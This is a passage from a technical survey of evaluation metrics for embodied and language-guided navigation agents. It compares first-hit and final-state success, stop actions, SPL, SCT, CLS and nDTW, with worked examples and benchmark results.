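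If an agent beats an otherwise identical one that never receives the instruction, the instruction must have helped, but perhaps only a little. The agent could pick out the word "kitchen", go to the nearest kitchen and ignore the rest of the instruction. A control that receives only the name of the final room would test for this. Similarly, beating a control that receives no images shows that vision helped, but not that the agent recognised the landmarks in the instruction.

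Researchers can also hide the goal after training, by replacing it with one from another episode. This takes much less compute than training a second agent, but it may understate what a blind agent could achieve, because the agent never learned to act without the right goal. Zhang and Li used a version of this test to check how far their models' rankings depended on the goal. They measured each ranking by its *normalised regret*, which is 0 if the top-ranked candidate is always the best one and 1 if it is no better than a random pick.

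On Push-T, the regret for the final candidates of JEPA-WM's small search was 0.53 with the right goal and 1.05 with the wrong one, judged by the images the candidates actually led to. For the preset sequences, it was 0.36 with the right goal and 0.38 with the wrong one, so almost all of the apparent skill at ranking them was independent of the goal. This may be because some of the sequences pushed the agent or block so far away that they looked bad for any goal.

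## When success is checked and who ends the episode

Both random and trained agents score higher when they only have to visit the goal once than when they have to be there at the end of the episode. In some tests, the difference is nearly the whole score. The difference depends on the timing rule, which sets when success is checked, and on who or what ends the episode.

### Five timing rules

In an episode that runs from step 0 to step T, let c_t be 1 if the agent or object is close enough to the goal at step t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot has to get within 0.5 m of a point 5 m down a corridor. It drives 0.25 m per step, passes the point, and takes a stop action after 30 steps, at 7.5 m. Here c_t is 1 only from step 18 to step 22.

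| Rule | Score for one episode | This robot |
|---|---|---|
| First hit | The largest of c₀, …, c_T | 1 |
| Final state | c_T | 0 |
| Held for k steps | 1 if c_t is 1 for k steps in a row, otherwise 0 | 1 for k up to 5, 0 for larger k |
| Share of time | (c₀ + … + c_T)/(T + 1) | 5/31, or 16% |
| Declared | c_σ if the agent takes a stop action at step σ, 0 if it never does | 0 |

First hit scores a trajectory at least as high as any other rule does, because every other rule also requires at least one step at the goal. The ranking of the other four depends on the trajectory. A robot that waits at the goal for a minute and then leaves passes a hold test but fails a final-state check, while one that arrives only at the last step does the reverse.

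Whether the robot in the corridor passes the hold rule depends on its speed. At 0.5 m per step, it would be near the goal for only three steps. At 2 m per step, it would go from 4 m to 6 m in one step, and even the first-hit rule would not count it as reaching the goal. Designers can avoid this by setting the hold time in seconds and checking the position often.

Final-state success doesn't prove that the robot stopped. With a limit of 20 steps, the same episode would end with the robot exactly on the goal and still moving at full speed. To rule this out, the criterion must also limit speed, or the simulator must keep running for a while after the robot arrives.

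### Why first-hit counting favours sweeping

Suppose a robot has to go to Anna's desk in an office with four identical desks, and it can't read the name plates. If it drives past all four, it scores 100% under the first-hit rule. If it must stop at the right desk, it can only guess and scores 25%. The final-state rule also gives 25%, since the robot can finish at only one desk. Adding a hold requirement to the first-hit rule still gives 100% if there is enough time, because the robot can wait for k steps at every desk.

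A stop action gives credit for recognising the desk. Let h be the chance that the robot recognises the right desk when it gets there, and f the chance that it mistakes a wrong desk for the right one. If it visits the desks in random order and stops at the first one that it takes for Anna's, its success rate is

h[1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + (1 − f)³]/4.

With h at 90% and f at 10%, this is 77%, and it falls to 57% if f rises to 30%. Under the first-hit rule, a robot that sweeps past every desk scores 100% however poor its vision. A tighter step limit would make sweeping harder, but it would also penalise a robot that has to search because it wasn't given the desk's location. Route-length measures such as SPL have some of the same effect.

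A robot arm can also pass a success check by moving one object after another until it has moved the right one. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 48 simulated scenes and recorded success when the requested conditions held during execution. They also recorded the first candidate object that the robot displaced by at least 5 cm, which shows whether it moved a wrong object first, even if it moved the right one later.

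For some scenes, Li and colleagues repeated the same starting state with a different object as the target each time. Ten trained policies chose correctly under every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. A chooser that ignored the instruction would have done so in 16%. A GPT-6 agent given the same scenes did so in 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. Recording the first choice therefore tests recognition without a stop action, but this works only when the robot has to move one of the candidates.

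### What ends an episode

An episode can end because the agent succeeds, does something it can't undo, runs out of time, or chooses to stop. *γ-Scape* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses all four endings in a benchmark of 220 household tasks for a two-armed wheeled robot.

The software checks the episode after every action. If the robot has broken a condition that it can't repair, the episode is a failure, even if all the goal conditions hold. Otherwise the episode ends as a success as soon as all the goal conditions hold. Success still counts if it comes on the action at which time runs out. If the robot stops before succeeding, the episode is a failure.

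The failure rule can end an episode long before the time limit. In one *γ-Scape* episode, an agent called RAX dropped a puzzle on the way to a bookcase and went looking for it. The robot's wheels lost contact with the floor during a turn, and the software ended the episode at step 5,609 of a possible 30,609.

The time limits are generous. For RAX, the limit in seconds is

B = 2(9.6L + 65M) + 300 + 300 × max(A, 1),

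where L is the length of the required route in metres, M is the number of handling operations, and A is the number of objects to pick up. For one object carried along an 8 m route (one pick and one placement), this comes to about 1,014 seconds, or more than 30,000 commands. RAX needed 217.5 simulated seconds for one successful retrieval. An agent that keeps its robot upright therefore has time for several attempts, and under automatic ending it needs only one to work.

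### What automatic ending leaves untested

First-hit and final-state success are identical if the software ends the episode at the first step where c_t is 1, because that step is also the last one and c_T is therefore 1. The robot in the corridor would succeed, because the software would halt it at 4.5 m. A paper can then accurately report that its agent was at the goal when the episode ended, even if the agent had not detected that it had arrived.

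The agent can also learn from the fact that an episode is still running. If the robot in the office knows the rule and the episode continues at the first desk, it can infer that the desk isn't Anna's. It wouldn't get this signal in a real office. Ending episodes automatically during training also means that the policy never experiences the moments after arrival, so it can't learn to stay.

*γ-Scape* reduces this weakness by requiring stillness in its goal conditions. In a typical placement task, the robot must let go of the object, and the object must then stay nearly still for half a second, so carrying a cup through the target region doesn't count as success. If either hand picks the object up again, the half second starts over.

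The protection doesn't extend to every task. One task's instruction is to open a drawer and leave it open, but the only success condition is that the drawer is open, by default at least 75% of the way. The condition has to hold after only one action by default, and an action lasts a thirtieth of a second. If the drawer then slid shut, this would go undetected because the episode would already be over.

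When researchers use the same platform to collect demonstrations, the software delays the end of the episode, which gives the robot time to finish letting go and move its arms away. The goal must still hold afterwards. A stricter test of the drawer task would need little more than this setting.

### The case for a stop action

The 2018 working group on navigation (Anderson and colleagues) recommended against ending an episode when the agent gets close to its goal, because this doesn't test whether the agent understood that it had arrived. They argued that the agent must not "merely stumble upon the goal", and proposed that it end the episode itself with a stop action called DONE.

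The argument is strongest when the robot has to do something next. A robot that doesn't detect that it has reached the fridge won't open the door. The argument is weaker when a person is watching and can press a button, or when a separate program decides when to switch from travelling to grasping.

One objection to requiring a stop action is that the success rate then combines two skills, reaching the goal and recognizing it. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and stops there in 50% of those, while another reaches it in 50% and stops there in 90% of those. Both score 45%, but the first needs better recognition and the second needs better navigation. Under the first-hit rule, they would score 90% and 50%.

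Reporting both rates, as language-guided navigation does, answers much of this objection. But the ratio between them doesn't isolate an agent's skill at stopping. In the original Room-to-Room tests of 2018, 77% of the trained agent's first hits were also final-state successes. The same was true of 72% of the random agent's first hits, though that agent always stopped after five moves and had no information about the goal. Nearly all of the trained agent's apparent skill at stopping could therefore come from taking routes of about the right length.

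Stopping too early also lowers the first-hit rate. An agent that stops at the wrong chair might have reached the right one a few steps later. To measure navigation alone, researchers can run the same agent again with the stop action disabled and automatic ending enabled. This is useful as long as nobody presents the result as the agent's ordinary success rate.

A stop action makes early training harder as well. In one of the standard scenarios from Anderson and colleagues, the agent can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or terminate. An untrained agent that picks among these five actions at random has only a 1.2% chance of taking 20 actions without ending the episode. It will rarely reach a distant goal, let alone stop there, so a reward for success alone gives it almost nothing to learn from.

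### Measured gaps between reaching and staying

Zhang, Chandra and da Silva (2026), in *What Should World Models Plan Over?*, report both first-hit and final-state success for seven planners. All of them use learned models to predict what will happen next. MotionPort, the paper's own system, searches over movements of the robot's body instead of over sequences of commands. In each setting, all the planners had the same goals and the same number of steps. There were 150 episodes each for Push-T and Cube:

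| Planner | Push-T, first hit | Push-T, final state | Cube, first hit | Cube, final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionPort | 92.7% | 84.7% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| SAGE | 44.0% | 39.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HWM | 47.3% | 32.0% | 61.3% | 17.3% |
| H-JEPA | 46.7% | 31.3% | 49.3% | 36.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 40.0% | 26.0% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| Hi-LeWM-C | 18.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| LeFlow | 17.3% | 0% | 92.0% | 0.7% |

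On Cube, LeFlow ranks second under the first-hit rule and sixth under the final-state rule. Its first-hit score of 92.0% is close to MotionPort's, but the cube was almost never at the goal position when the episode ended. On Push-T, SAGE rises from fourth under the first-hit rule to second under the final-state rule.

The gaps vary by task as well as by planner. In the standard version of FourRoom, where the agent has to pass through two doorways, six of the seven planners lost none of their successes by the end. Hi-LeWM-C fell from 38% to 10%, which suggests that the episodes continued after the agent arrived. In the standard version of AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, MotionPort led H-JEPA by 92% to 78% on first hits. Both finished at the goal in 76% of the 50 episodes, so MotionPort's whole lead came from episodes where the robot reached the goal but didn't stay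 there.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why planners lose the cube. HWM made 600 planning decisions in its 150 Cube episodes, and at 106 of them the cube was already within 4 cm of its target. The next movement moved it back out of that range in 45 cases, and in 44 of these HWM had forecast that it would stay within range. Across all 106 decisions, its forecasts of the cube's position were wrong by 6.4 cm on average, more than the radius of the target region. With errors that large, the planner couldn't reliably distinguish a movement that would keep the cube in place from one that would remove it.

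Poor forecasts don't explain every loss. A version of MotionPort without its usual way of grouping similar movements lost the cube in 76 of 113 such decisions. It forecast that the cube would stay inside in only 18 of those 76. In most of the others, the planner apparently chose a movement even though its model predicted that the cube would leave.

The full MotionPort lost the cube in only 3 of 41 such decisions. However, its high final-state score on Cube is weaker evidence that it can hold a goal than it seems, because the cube usually arrived with little time left to lose it. The cube was in place at the end of 138 episodes but at only 41 decisions, so in at least 97 episodes it must have arrived after the last decision, which came at step 25 and covered the final five steps.

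HWM had more opportunities to lose the cube, so the loss per decision is a better measure of how well each method holds it than the final scores. MotionPort still does clearly better, at 7% against 42% for HWM. A more direct test would run every episode for the same length of time after the cube first reaches the goal, whether it arrives early or late. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gap between their two rates doesn't show whether success was uninterrupted, since a cube that leaves the goal and returns counts as a success under both.

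### Goals that the agent undoes

Timing matters differently when a task has several parts, because the agent can complete one part and then spoil it while working on another. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose AI agents on 30 tasks with a simulated robot arm. The agent has to end the episode itself, and running out of time counts as a failure.

In two of the tasks, the agent prepares a cooking area. A moka pot and a frying pan must be on separate stoves, both stoves must be turned on, and the microwave must be open. The agent can do these in any order, but only the goals that hold at the end count. If it opens the microwave and later knocks the door shut, it gets no credit for the microwave.

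In *γ-Scape*, spoiling one part of the task also prevents full success, because all the final conditions must hold at the same time. But its progress score still includes credit for a completed step even if the agent later undoes it. The same run could therefore earn partial credit for the microwave in *γ-Scape* and none in the other benchmark. Such progress scores show how far an agent got but are a poor guide to the kitchen's final state.

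Diao and colleagues divided their five hardest long tasks into 20 stages and examined the failures. Of the stages that GPT-6 Astra reached but failed, 52.9% involved interference between stages, such as blocking a later step or disturbing something that was already right. The figure was zero for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but they completed only 5.0% and 6.7% of all stages, compared with 36.7% for Astra, so they had little completed work to disturb. The choice between crediting a goal once and checking it at the end will probably matter more on tasks like these as agents improve.

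The two benchmarks also combine repeated attempts in opposite ways, which affects the headline figures more than any of these details. *γ-Scape* takes the best of three attempts at each task, while *LIBERO-Agent* counts a shorter task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would score 97% under the first rule and 34% under the second.

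Older manipulation benchmarks also differ in how they count success. ManiSkill's software reports first-hit success ("success once") and final-state success ("success at end") separately. In its PickCube task the arm must also be nearly still, so carrying the cube quickly through the goal doesn't count under either rule. Meta-World's code has a switch that ends an episode at the first success, which makes the two rates the same. Otherwise a researcher can report either one, so readers can compare two Meta-World percentages only if both papers state which rule they used.

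### Choosing a rule for the task

First-hit success suits tasks whose result lasts after the agent stops acting. Once a robot has pressed a lift button, the lift is on its way, so the finger does not need to stay there. The criterion should register the press rather than the finger's distance from the button. It should also count wrong presses against the robot, which could otherwise succeed by pressing every button on the panel.

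Some tasks require an event to happen a set number of times. One *LIBERO-Agent* task requires two separate pours of tomato sauce into a frying pan, and the evaluator rejects a third. Under a plain first-hit rule for the second pour, an agent could keep pouring and still succeed.

In a parking task, the agent should have to declare that it has finished, because a driver has to know that the car is in the space before getting out. The car should be at rest when the agent does this, and a second check a few seconds later would catch a car that rolls away. If the agent has no stop action, a reasonable substitute is to check at the end of the episode that the car is in the space and below a speed limit, as long as the episode continues well past the usual time of arrival.

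In a balancing task, success at a single step shows very little, even if it is the last step. Suppose two robots each carry a tray for 1,000 steps. One keeps it level for 900 steps and then tilts it for the last 100. The other tilts it for one step in every ten. Both keep the tray level 90% of the time, but the longest level stretch is 900 steps for the first robot and 9 for the second. If the tray holds full glasses, both have failed, and k should be the full 1,000 steps.

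## Scoring the route as well as the destination

An agent can stop in the right place after wandering through half the building or ignoring the route it was told to take. Navigation researchers therefore also score the path, usually by its length and, when an instruction describes a route, by how closely the agent followed that route.

### Success weighted by path length

The most common route measure is *SPL*, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 as the main measure for navigation. Over N episodes it is

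SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the geodesic distance from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path that the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 m and a successful agent travels 12.5 m, the episode scores 10/12.5 = 0.8. A failed episode scores 0 whatever the route. The maximum in the denominator caps the score at 1, because an agent that stops just inside the success radius can travel slightly less than ℓ.

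Longer paths take more time and wear out the robot, which is the practical reason *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022), a survey, gives for penalising length. SPL can also lower the score of a robot that meets the criterion by sweeping. Suppose the four desks in the earlier office example are at the ends of four corridors, each 5 m from the robot's starting point, and the episode ends automatically at the right desk. A robot that tries the corridors in random order travels 5, 15, 25 or 35 m. Its success rate is 100%, but its SPL is only 42%. But if the desks were all along one corridor, the robot would pass them on the shortest path to the last one, and sweeping would not lower its SPL.

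Like a tight step limit, SPL penalises a robot for having to search. The shortest path is what an agent with a complete map would take, so even the best possible searcher may be unable to score an SPL of 1. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in unfamiliar, reasonably complex buildings, and suggested measuring people's SPL on each dataset for comparison.

SPL can be undefined or misleading when an episode starts with the success criterion already met. If the benchmark measures ℓ to the nearest point that satisfies the criterion, ℓ is zero. An agent that stops at once then has an undefined score of 0/0, and one that takes a step before stopping scores 0 despite succeeding. If the benchmark instead measures ℓ to the goal itself, an agent that starts 0.3 m from the goal with a 0.4 m threshold can stop immediately and score 1. Anderson and colleagues' standard scenarios avoid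 both problems by keeping the start and goal at least 1 m apart.

SPL depends only on success and path length, so it doesn't penalize faults that leave both unchanged. A robot that drives straight to the goal gets the same score even if it first turns on the spot for a minute or moves at a tenth of its normal speed. A 12.5 m route through the bedroom scores the same as a 12.5 m route through the kitchen, even if the instruction was to go through the kitchen.

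### Counting time instead of distance

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* addresses the robot's speed with a measure called *SCT*:

SCT = S T / max(C, T),

where C is the time that the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same dynamics could have reached the goal. The robots in the paper had a top speed of 0.25 m/s and could turn at 10 degrees per second. At those speeds a straight 10 m journey takes 40 seconds, and a full turn on the spot adds another 36. A robot that made the turn would still have an SPL of 1, but its SCT would be 40/76, or 0.53.

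The paper mainly concerned robots that can steer while driving. Many navigation simulators use *point-turn* motion, where the agent has to stop before it turns. A robot with *unicycle* motion can drive and turn at the same time, so it can round a corner in a smooth curve. The curve is slightly longer than two straight segments with a sharp turn between them, but the robot finishes sooner. SPL therefore gives the slower motion a higher score.

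Both kinds of agent trained in simulation with the same top speeds and were tested on 497 episodes in buildings not used for training. The training reward initially included a bonus for getting closer to the goal along the shortest path, but this bonus shrank to zero over time. Agents had different success rates, so the paper also compared them on the 87% of episodes that all its agents solved.

| Agent | Success | SPL | SCT | SPL on shared successes | SCT on shared successes |
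|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-turn | 94.0% | 87.9% | 66.0% | 94.9% | 71.8% |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | 98.8% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Unicycle, 15 actions | 95.8% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 91.1% |

On the shared successes, the point-turn agent had the shortest paths and the longest times. The same happened in 12 runs on a physical robot in an apartment. The unicycle agent with six actions averaged 48 seconds and 7.0 m, while the point-turn agent averaged 74 seconds and 6.8 m. The point-turn agent scored higher on SPL, 91% to 89%, but lower on SCT, 37% to 57%.

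Rewarding short paths during training also hurt one agent's performance. When the bonus for approaching the goal along the shortest path stayed in place throughout training, the six-action unicycle agent's SCT was 82.2% instead of 88.9%, and its success rate was 93.2% instead of 98.8%. The point-turn agent's results hardly changed, because its shortest and fastest routes are nearly the same.

SCT is harder to compute than SPL. The benchmark needs a map and a model of how the robot moves, and T comes from a search program that only approximates the fastest route. The paper also used the unicycle robot's fastest time as T for every agent. This makes the agents' speeds comparable, but a point-turn agent can't score 100% on a route with corners.

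### Shortcuts in instructed routes

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "go through the kitchen and wait by the dining table", and a door leads straight from the hall to the dining room. An agent that acts only on the words "dining table" and takes the door succeeds with an SPL of 1. An agent that follows the whole instruction also succeeds, but gets a lower SPL because its path is longer.

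Early results on Room-to-Room (R2R) could not reveal this behaviour because each R2R instruction describes a reference route that is the shortest path from start to goal. An agent that went straight to the goal was therefore also following the instruction. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) identified this problem and introduced a new dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), to expose it.

Each R4R route joins two R2R routes, the second starting close to the end of the first, and its instruction joins their two instructions. In the buildings held out from training, the average reference route is 20.2 m and the average shortest path from start to goal is 10.1 m. An agent that exactly follows a route with those lengths gets an SPL of 0.5, while one that ignores the instruction and goes directly to the goal gets an SPL of 1.

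Joining routes made some R4R routes double back and end near their start, so chance successes are more common. A random agent finished within 3 m of the goal in 13.8% of R4R episodes, compared with 5.2% in R2R.

*Room-Across-Room* (RxR, 2020) creates each route by choosing a sequence of rooms and taking the shortest path that visits them in that order, rather than joining existing routes. The routes are up to 40 m long and vary widely in length, so an agent gains less than in R2R from learning the typical route length.

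### Comparing a path with a reference

Jain and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a path matches the reference, *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS). Let R be the reference route, with |R| recorded points, and P the agent's path. For each reference point r, d(r, P) is its distance from the nearest recorded point of P. The *path coverage* is the average of a score that decays with this distance:

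PC = (1/|R|) Σ exp(−d(r, P)/d_th),

where d_th is the success threshold, 3 m in R2R. An agent that covers half of the route should have travelled about half its length, so the expected length is E = PC × length(R). The *length score* compares this with the agent's actual length, and CLS is the product of coverage and length score:

LS = E / (E + |E − length(P)|)

CLS = PC × LS.

CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits places. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and return. If the robot makes the same loop backwards, it reaches the bedroom before it has the newspaper, but its CLS is the same.

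Their alternative adapts *dynamic time warping* (DTW), an older method for comparing sequences that differ in speed. It pairs the points of the two routes in order, starting with the two starting points and ending with the two end points. A point can have several partners, but every point needs at least one, and the pairing can't go backwards. DTW(R, P) is the smallest total distance between partners that these rules allow. *Normalized dynamic time warping* (nDTW) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and SDTW sets that score to zero for failed episodes:

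nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, P) / (|R| × d_th))

SDTW = S × nDTW.

As an example, suppose a flat is open-plan, so walking distance is straight-line distance, and positions are in metres. The reference route goes from the start at (0, 0) to the kitchen at (0, 6), across the kitchen to (8, 6), and down to the goal at (8, 0), a total of 20 m. Agent A takes a similar route that is 1 m off in the kitchen: (0, 0), (0, 5), (8, 5), (8, 0). Agent B goes straight from (0, 0) to (8, 0).

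Agent A's points pair off one to one, with distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so DTW is 2 and nDTW is exp(−2/12) = 0.85.

Agent B has only two points, so at least one must be matched with several points on the other path. The calculation fills a table of running totals. Each cell holds the distance between its two points plus the smallest total among the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above-left.

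| Reference point | Agent B at (0, 0) | Agent B at (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 10 |
| (8, 6) | 16 | 12 |
| (8, 0) | 24 | 12 |

For example, (8, 6) is 6 m from (8, 0), and the smallest neighbouring total is 6, so the cell for that pair is 6 + 6 = 12. The bottom right cell, also 12, is the DTW, so nDTW is exp(−12/12) = 0.37. Both agents succeed, so their SDTW scores equal their nDTW scores.

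| Route | Length | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, followed exactly | 20 m | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent A, 1 m off in the kitchen | 18 m | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Agent B, shortcut | 8 m | 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

SPL ranks these routes in the opposite order from CLS and nDTW. The shortcut still gets more than a third of the maximum fidelity score because it has the same start and goal as the other route.

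nDTW depends on how densely the agent's path is recorded, although Ilharco and colleagues describe it as insensitive to the density of points. Each extra point on the agent's path adds a distance to the total, but nDTW divides that total only by the number of reference points. If an agent followed the reference exactly and the simulator recorded its position every 2 m, DTW against the four reference points would be 16 and nDTW only 0.26, lower than the shortcut's 0.37. Recording all the routes every 2 m fixes this, giving the exact follower a score of 1 and the shortcut 0.28.

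An agent can score above zero on nDTW without trying to follow the route, just as it can on success rate. On a straight 9.5 m reference route, about the R2R average, an agent that never moves is on average 4.75 m from the reference points and scores 21%. In Ilharco and colleagues' tests, random agents scored 27.9% on R2R and 18.5% on R4R, so an nDTW of 30% on R4R is only 11.5 points better than random. Random agents score lower on SDTW, 4.1% on R4R, because most of their episodes fail.

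### How agents trained for the goal scored

Both 2019 papers trained one agent with a reward for getting to the goal and another with a reward that included fidelity to the reference. Jain and colleagues used CLS for the fidelity reward, and Ilharco and colleagues used gains in nDTW. These are the R4R results in buildings held out from training:

| Agent | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
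| Random (Ilharco and colleagues) | 13.7% | 2.2% | 22.3% | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Goal reward (Jain and colleagues) | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fidelity reward (Jain and colleagues) | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Goal reward (Ilharco and colleagues) | 28.7% | 15.0% | 33.4% | 26.9% | 11.4% |
| Fidelity reward (Ilharco and colleagues) | 28.5% | 21.4% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |

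In Jain and colleagues' test, the agent trained for the goal succeeded twice as often as the random agent but followed the route slightly less closely. Its SPL was higher than that of the agent trained for fidelity, but its CLS was 14 points lower. On R2R, the same two training methods produced similar agents, with success rates of 41.1% and 40.8% and CLS scores of 47.4% and 50.9%, as expected when every reference route is a shortest path.

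Rewarding an agent for CLS raises its CLS almost by definition, so removing parts of the instruction is a better test of whether the agent uses them. When given only the last five words or punctuation marks, the agent trained for the goal still had a CLS of 20.4%, while the CLS-trained agent's score fell from 34.6% to 25.3%. With no instruction, the agent trained for the goal still reached it in 19.0% of episodes, two thirds of its usual rate. It evidently made little use of the route description.

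However, much of this agent's low CLS probably came from wandering, which the length score penalises, rather than from shortcuts. It travelled 32.5 m on average, more than three times the average shortest path. Dividing its SPL by its success rate gives an average efficiency of 36% in successful episodes, so even when it succeeded, it tended to travel much further than necessary. The usual measures would allow an agent to head straight for the dining table, as in the example, but the agents of 2019 were seldom good enough at navigation to do so.

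A fidelity reward also helped much less in Ilharco and colleagues' test, adding 2 points of CLS and about 1 point of SDTW. The agent trained for fidelity scored higher on SPL in that test, but they attribute this to its path lengths being closer to those of the references, not to better route-following. Neither paper's SPL result is therefore a reliable measure of whether an agent followed its instructions.

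### Agreement with human judgement

Jain and colleagues did not compare CLS with human opinion. Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to rank paths on randomly generated maps. Each set had one reference path and five alternatives, which the rater ranked by how much they would like a robot to take each one if told to follow the reference. The 505 sets contained 2,525 pairs of paths. For each set, the researchers checked which of two measures correlated better with the rater's ranking.

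They compared nDTW with measures that score every path, and SDTW with measures based on success:

| Comparison | Sets where the DTW measure agreed better | Sets where the other measure agreed better |
|---|---|---|
| nDTW against CLS | 162 | 46 |
| nDTW against distance from the goal at the end | 254 | 9 |
| SDTW against SPL | 219 | 17 |
| SDTW against success rate | 219 | 16 |

We can learn little from the lopsided result against SPL, because raters were told to care about the reference path, which SPL does not use. The comparison with CLS is fairer, since both measures use the reference, and nDTW agreed better with the raters in 78% of the sets without a tie. That is decent evidence that people notice the order of a route, or something else that CLS misses. But the raters saw lines on an abstract grid, with no rooms or written instructions. Had they seen rooms, they might have been more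 forgiving of a 2 m deviation within a kitchen than of one that took the robot into a different room. The counts also show only which measure agreed better, not how closely either matched the rankings.

### Measures in current use

SPL and the DTW measures are now standard in language-guided navigation, while CLS and SCT are much less common. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine measures for the field, including SPL, nDTW and SDTW, but not CLS or SCT. *P3Nav* (2026), a navigation system paper, defines the same three route measures. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) still reports CLS on R2R, alongside SPL.

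The choice of metric often depends on the dataset. *CLEAR* (2022) uses nDTW as the main measure for RxR but success rate and SPL for R2R, and *PRET* (2024) calls SPL unsuitable for RxR. An agent that obeys an RxR instruction usually has to take a longer path than the shortest one, which SPL penalizes. On R2R, a good SPL is compatible with following the route, but it is weak evidence that the agent understood the instruction.

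*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) evaluates a physical robot mainly by SPL and nDTW, but gives the nDTW formula as 1 minus a ratio of two distances instead of the usual exponential. If its code matches that formula, its nDTW scores aren't comparable with other papers', even though they share the name. The robot also steers like a car and can't turn on the spot, so it may be unable to take the sharp corners of a shortest path. A completion-time measure based on the robot's dynamics would suit it better than SPL.

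### More than one good route

Scoring against a single reference path can penalise an agent for a harmless choice, such as passing a table on the left instead of the right. Jain and colleagues' measure does this by design, because they required that only an exact match with the reference get a perfect score. They criticised SPL for giving full marks to every shortest path.

They reply that penalties should be gradual. When points on the agent's path and the reference match one to one, an average gap of 0.5 m gives an nDTW of 0.85, and an average gap of 1 m gives 0.72. Passing the table on the other side therefore lowers the score, but far less than skipping the kitchen does. Older measures that compare sequences of moves are harsher. Success weighted by edit distance checks only whether the moves are identical, so an agent that walks parallel to the reference can score zero.

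Gradual penalties don't help when the good routes are far apart. If the kitchen has two doors at opposite ends and the instruction mentions neither, an agent that uses a different door from the reference route may lose as much as one that skips the kitchen. A benchmark could store several reference routes for such an instruction and keep the agent's best score among them. This takes more annotation, but only for instructions that allow more than one good route. When an instruction names only a destination, there is little reason to score fidelity to a route.

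The reference route can also be poor. Because R4R's builders joined two separate instructions, the agent sometimes has to leave a room, wait outside, then turn round and enter another, and few people would give directions like that. But an inefficient route can still be a good reference. Jain and colleagues point out that in a search-and-rescue operation, the direct path could take a robot into an area more likely to collapse, and the person giving the instruction may know this when the robot doesn't.

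Designers can also filter out bad references. *VLN-NF* (2026) includes instructions with false premises and uses reference routes for searching a room. A program generates each route by starting at the door and repeatedly moving to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most unseen objects. This can lead into a dead end, so the benchmark discards any route that reveals less than 85% of the room's objects. Raising the cut-off to 90% or 95% did not change the ranking of the methods. That is reassuring about coverage, but the remaining routes may still be inefficient, because a route can reveal every object and be longer than necessary.

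### One number for success and efficiency

SPL, SCT and SDTW each multiply success by a second quantity, so agents that behave differently can get the same score. An agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that takes the shortest path in half of its episodes and fails in the rest. In the completion-time experiment above, the point-turn agent and the six-action unicycle agent had almost equal SPL scores, 87.9% and 88.1%, because the point-turn agent took shorter paths but failed more often.

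Anderson and colleagues wanted a single number so that researchers could rank agents by a common standard, but they also encouraged reporting other measures, such as the final distance to the goal, the full distribution of path efficiency, and the time and energy used. The simplest addition is the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency in successful episodes, so a reader with both numbers can tell how often an agent succeeds and how efficient its successful paths are.

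That average can still mislead when agents solve different episodes. An agent that solves some difficult episodes with a few wrong turns may look less efficient than one that solves only the easy ones. Comparing agents only on the episodes they all solved, as in the completion-time paper, removes this problem. But one weak agent can shrink the shared set to the easiest episodes, so the comparison works best between agents with similar success rates.

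Under SDTW, an agent that follows a long route perfectly but stops 3.1 m from the goal scores zero, the same as one that walks off in the wrong direction. Ilharco and colleagues hoped the field would adopt SDTW as its single summary measure, but reporting nDTW with it, as *P3Nav* does, would show which failure occurred.

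## Collisions, forbidden routes and required events

An agent can follow its instructed route and stop in the right place but still scrape along the walls. Its SPL and nDTW scores barely change when this happens, because they depend only on the path's positions and length. To count such an episode as a failure, a benchmark needs conditions on what happens between start and goal, the term H in the success criterion formula.

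### Checks on a trajectory

Suppose a domestic robot has to pick up a mug, rinse it at the sink and put it on a rack, without crossing a wet patch of floor. Let w_t be 1 if the robot is on the wet patch at step t, and 0 otherwise. The robot has kept off the patch if

max(w₀, …, w_T) = 0.

One step on the wet floor fails the episode, and nothing the robot does later can make up for it.

Rinsing is a required event. If r_t is 1 when water is running over the mug at step t, the condition is

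max(r₀, …, r_T) = 1.

The order matters too, because the mug should be clean when the robot puts it on the rack. The robot must pick up the mug, rinse it and rack it at steps t₁ < t₂ < t₃, respectively. A program can check this with a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one whenever the next event in this sequence happens. The episode passes if the counter reaches 3.

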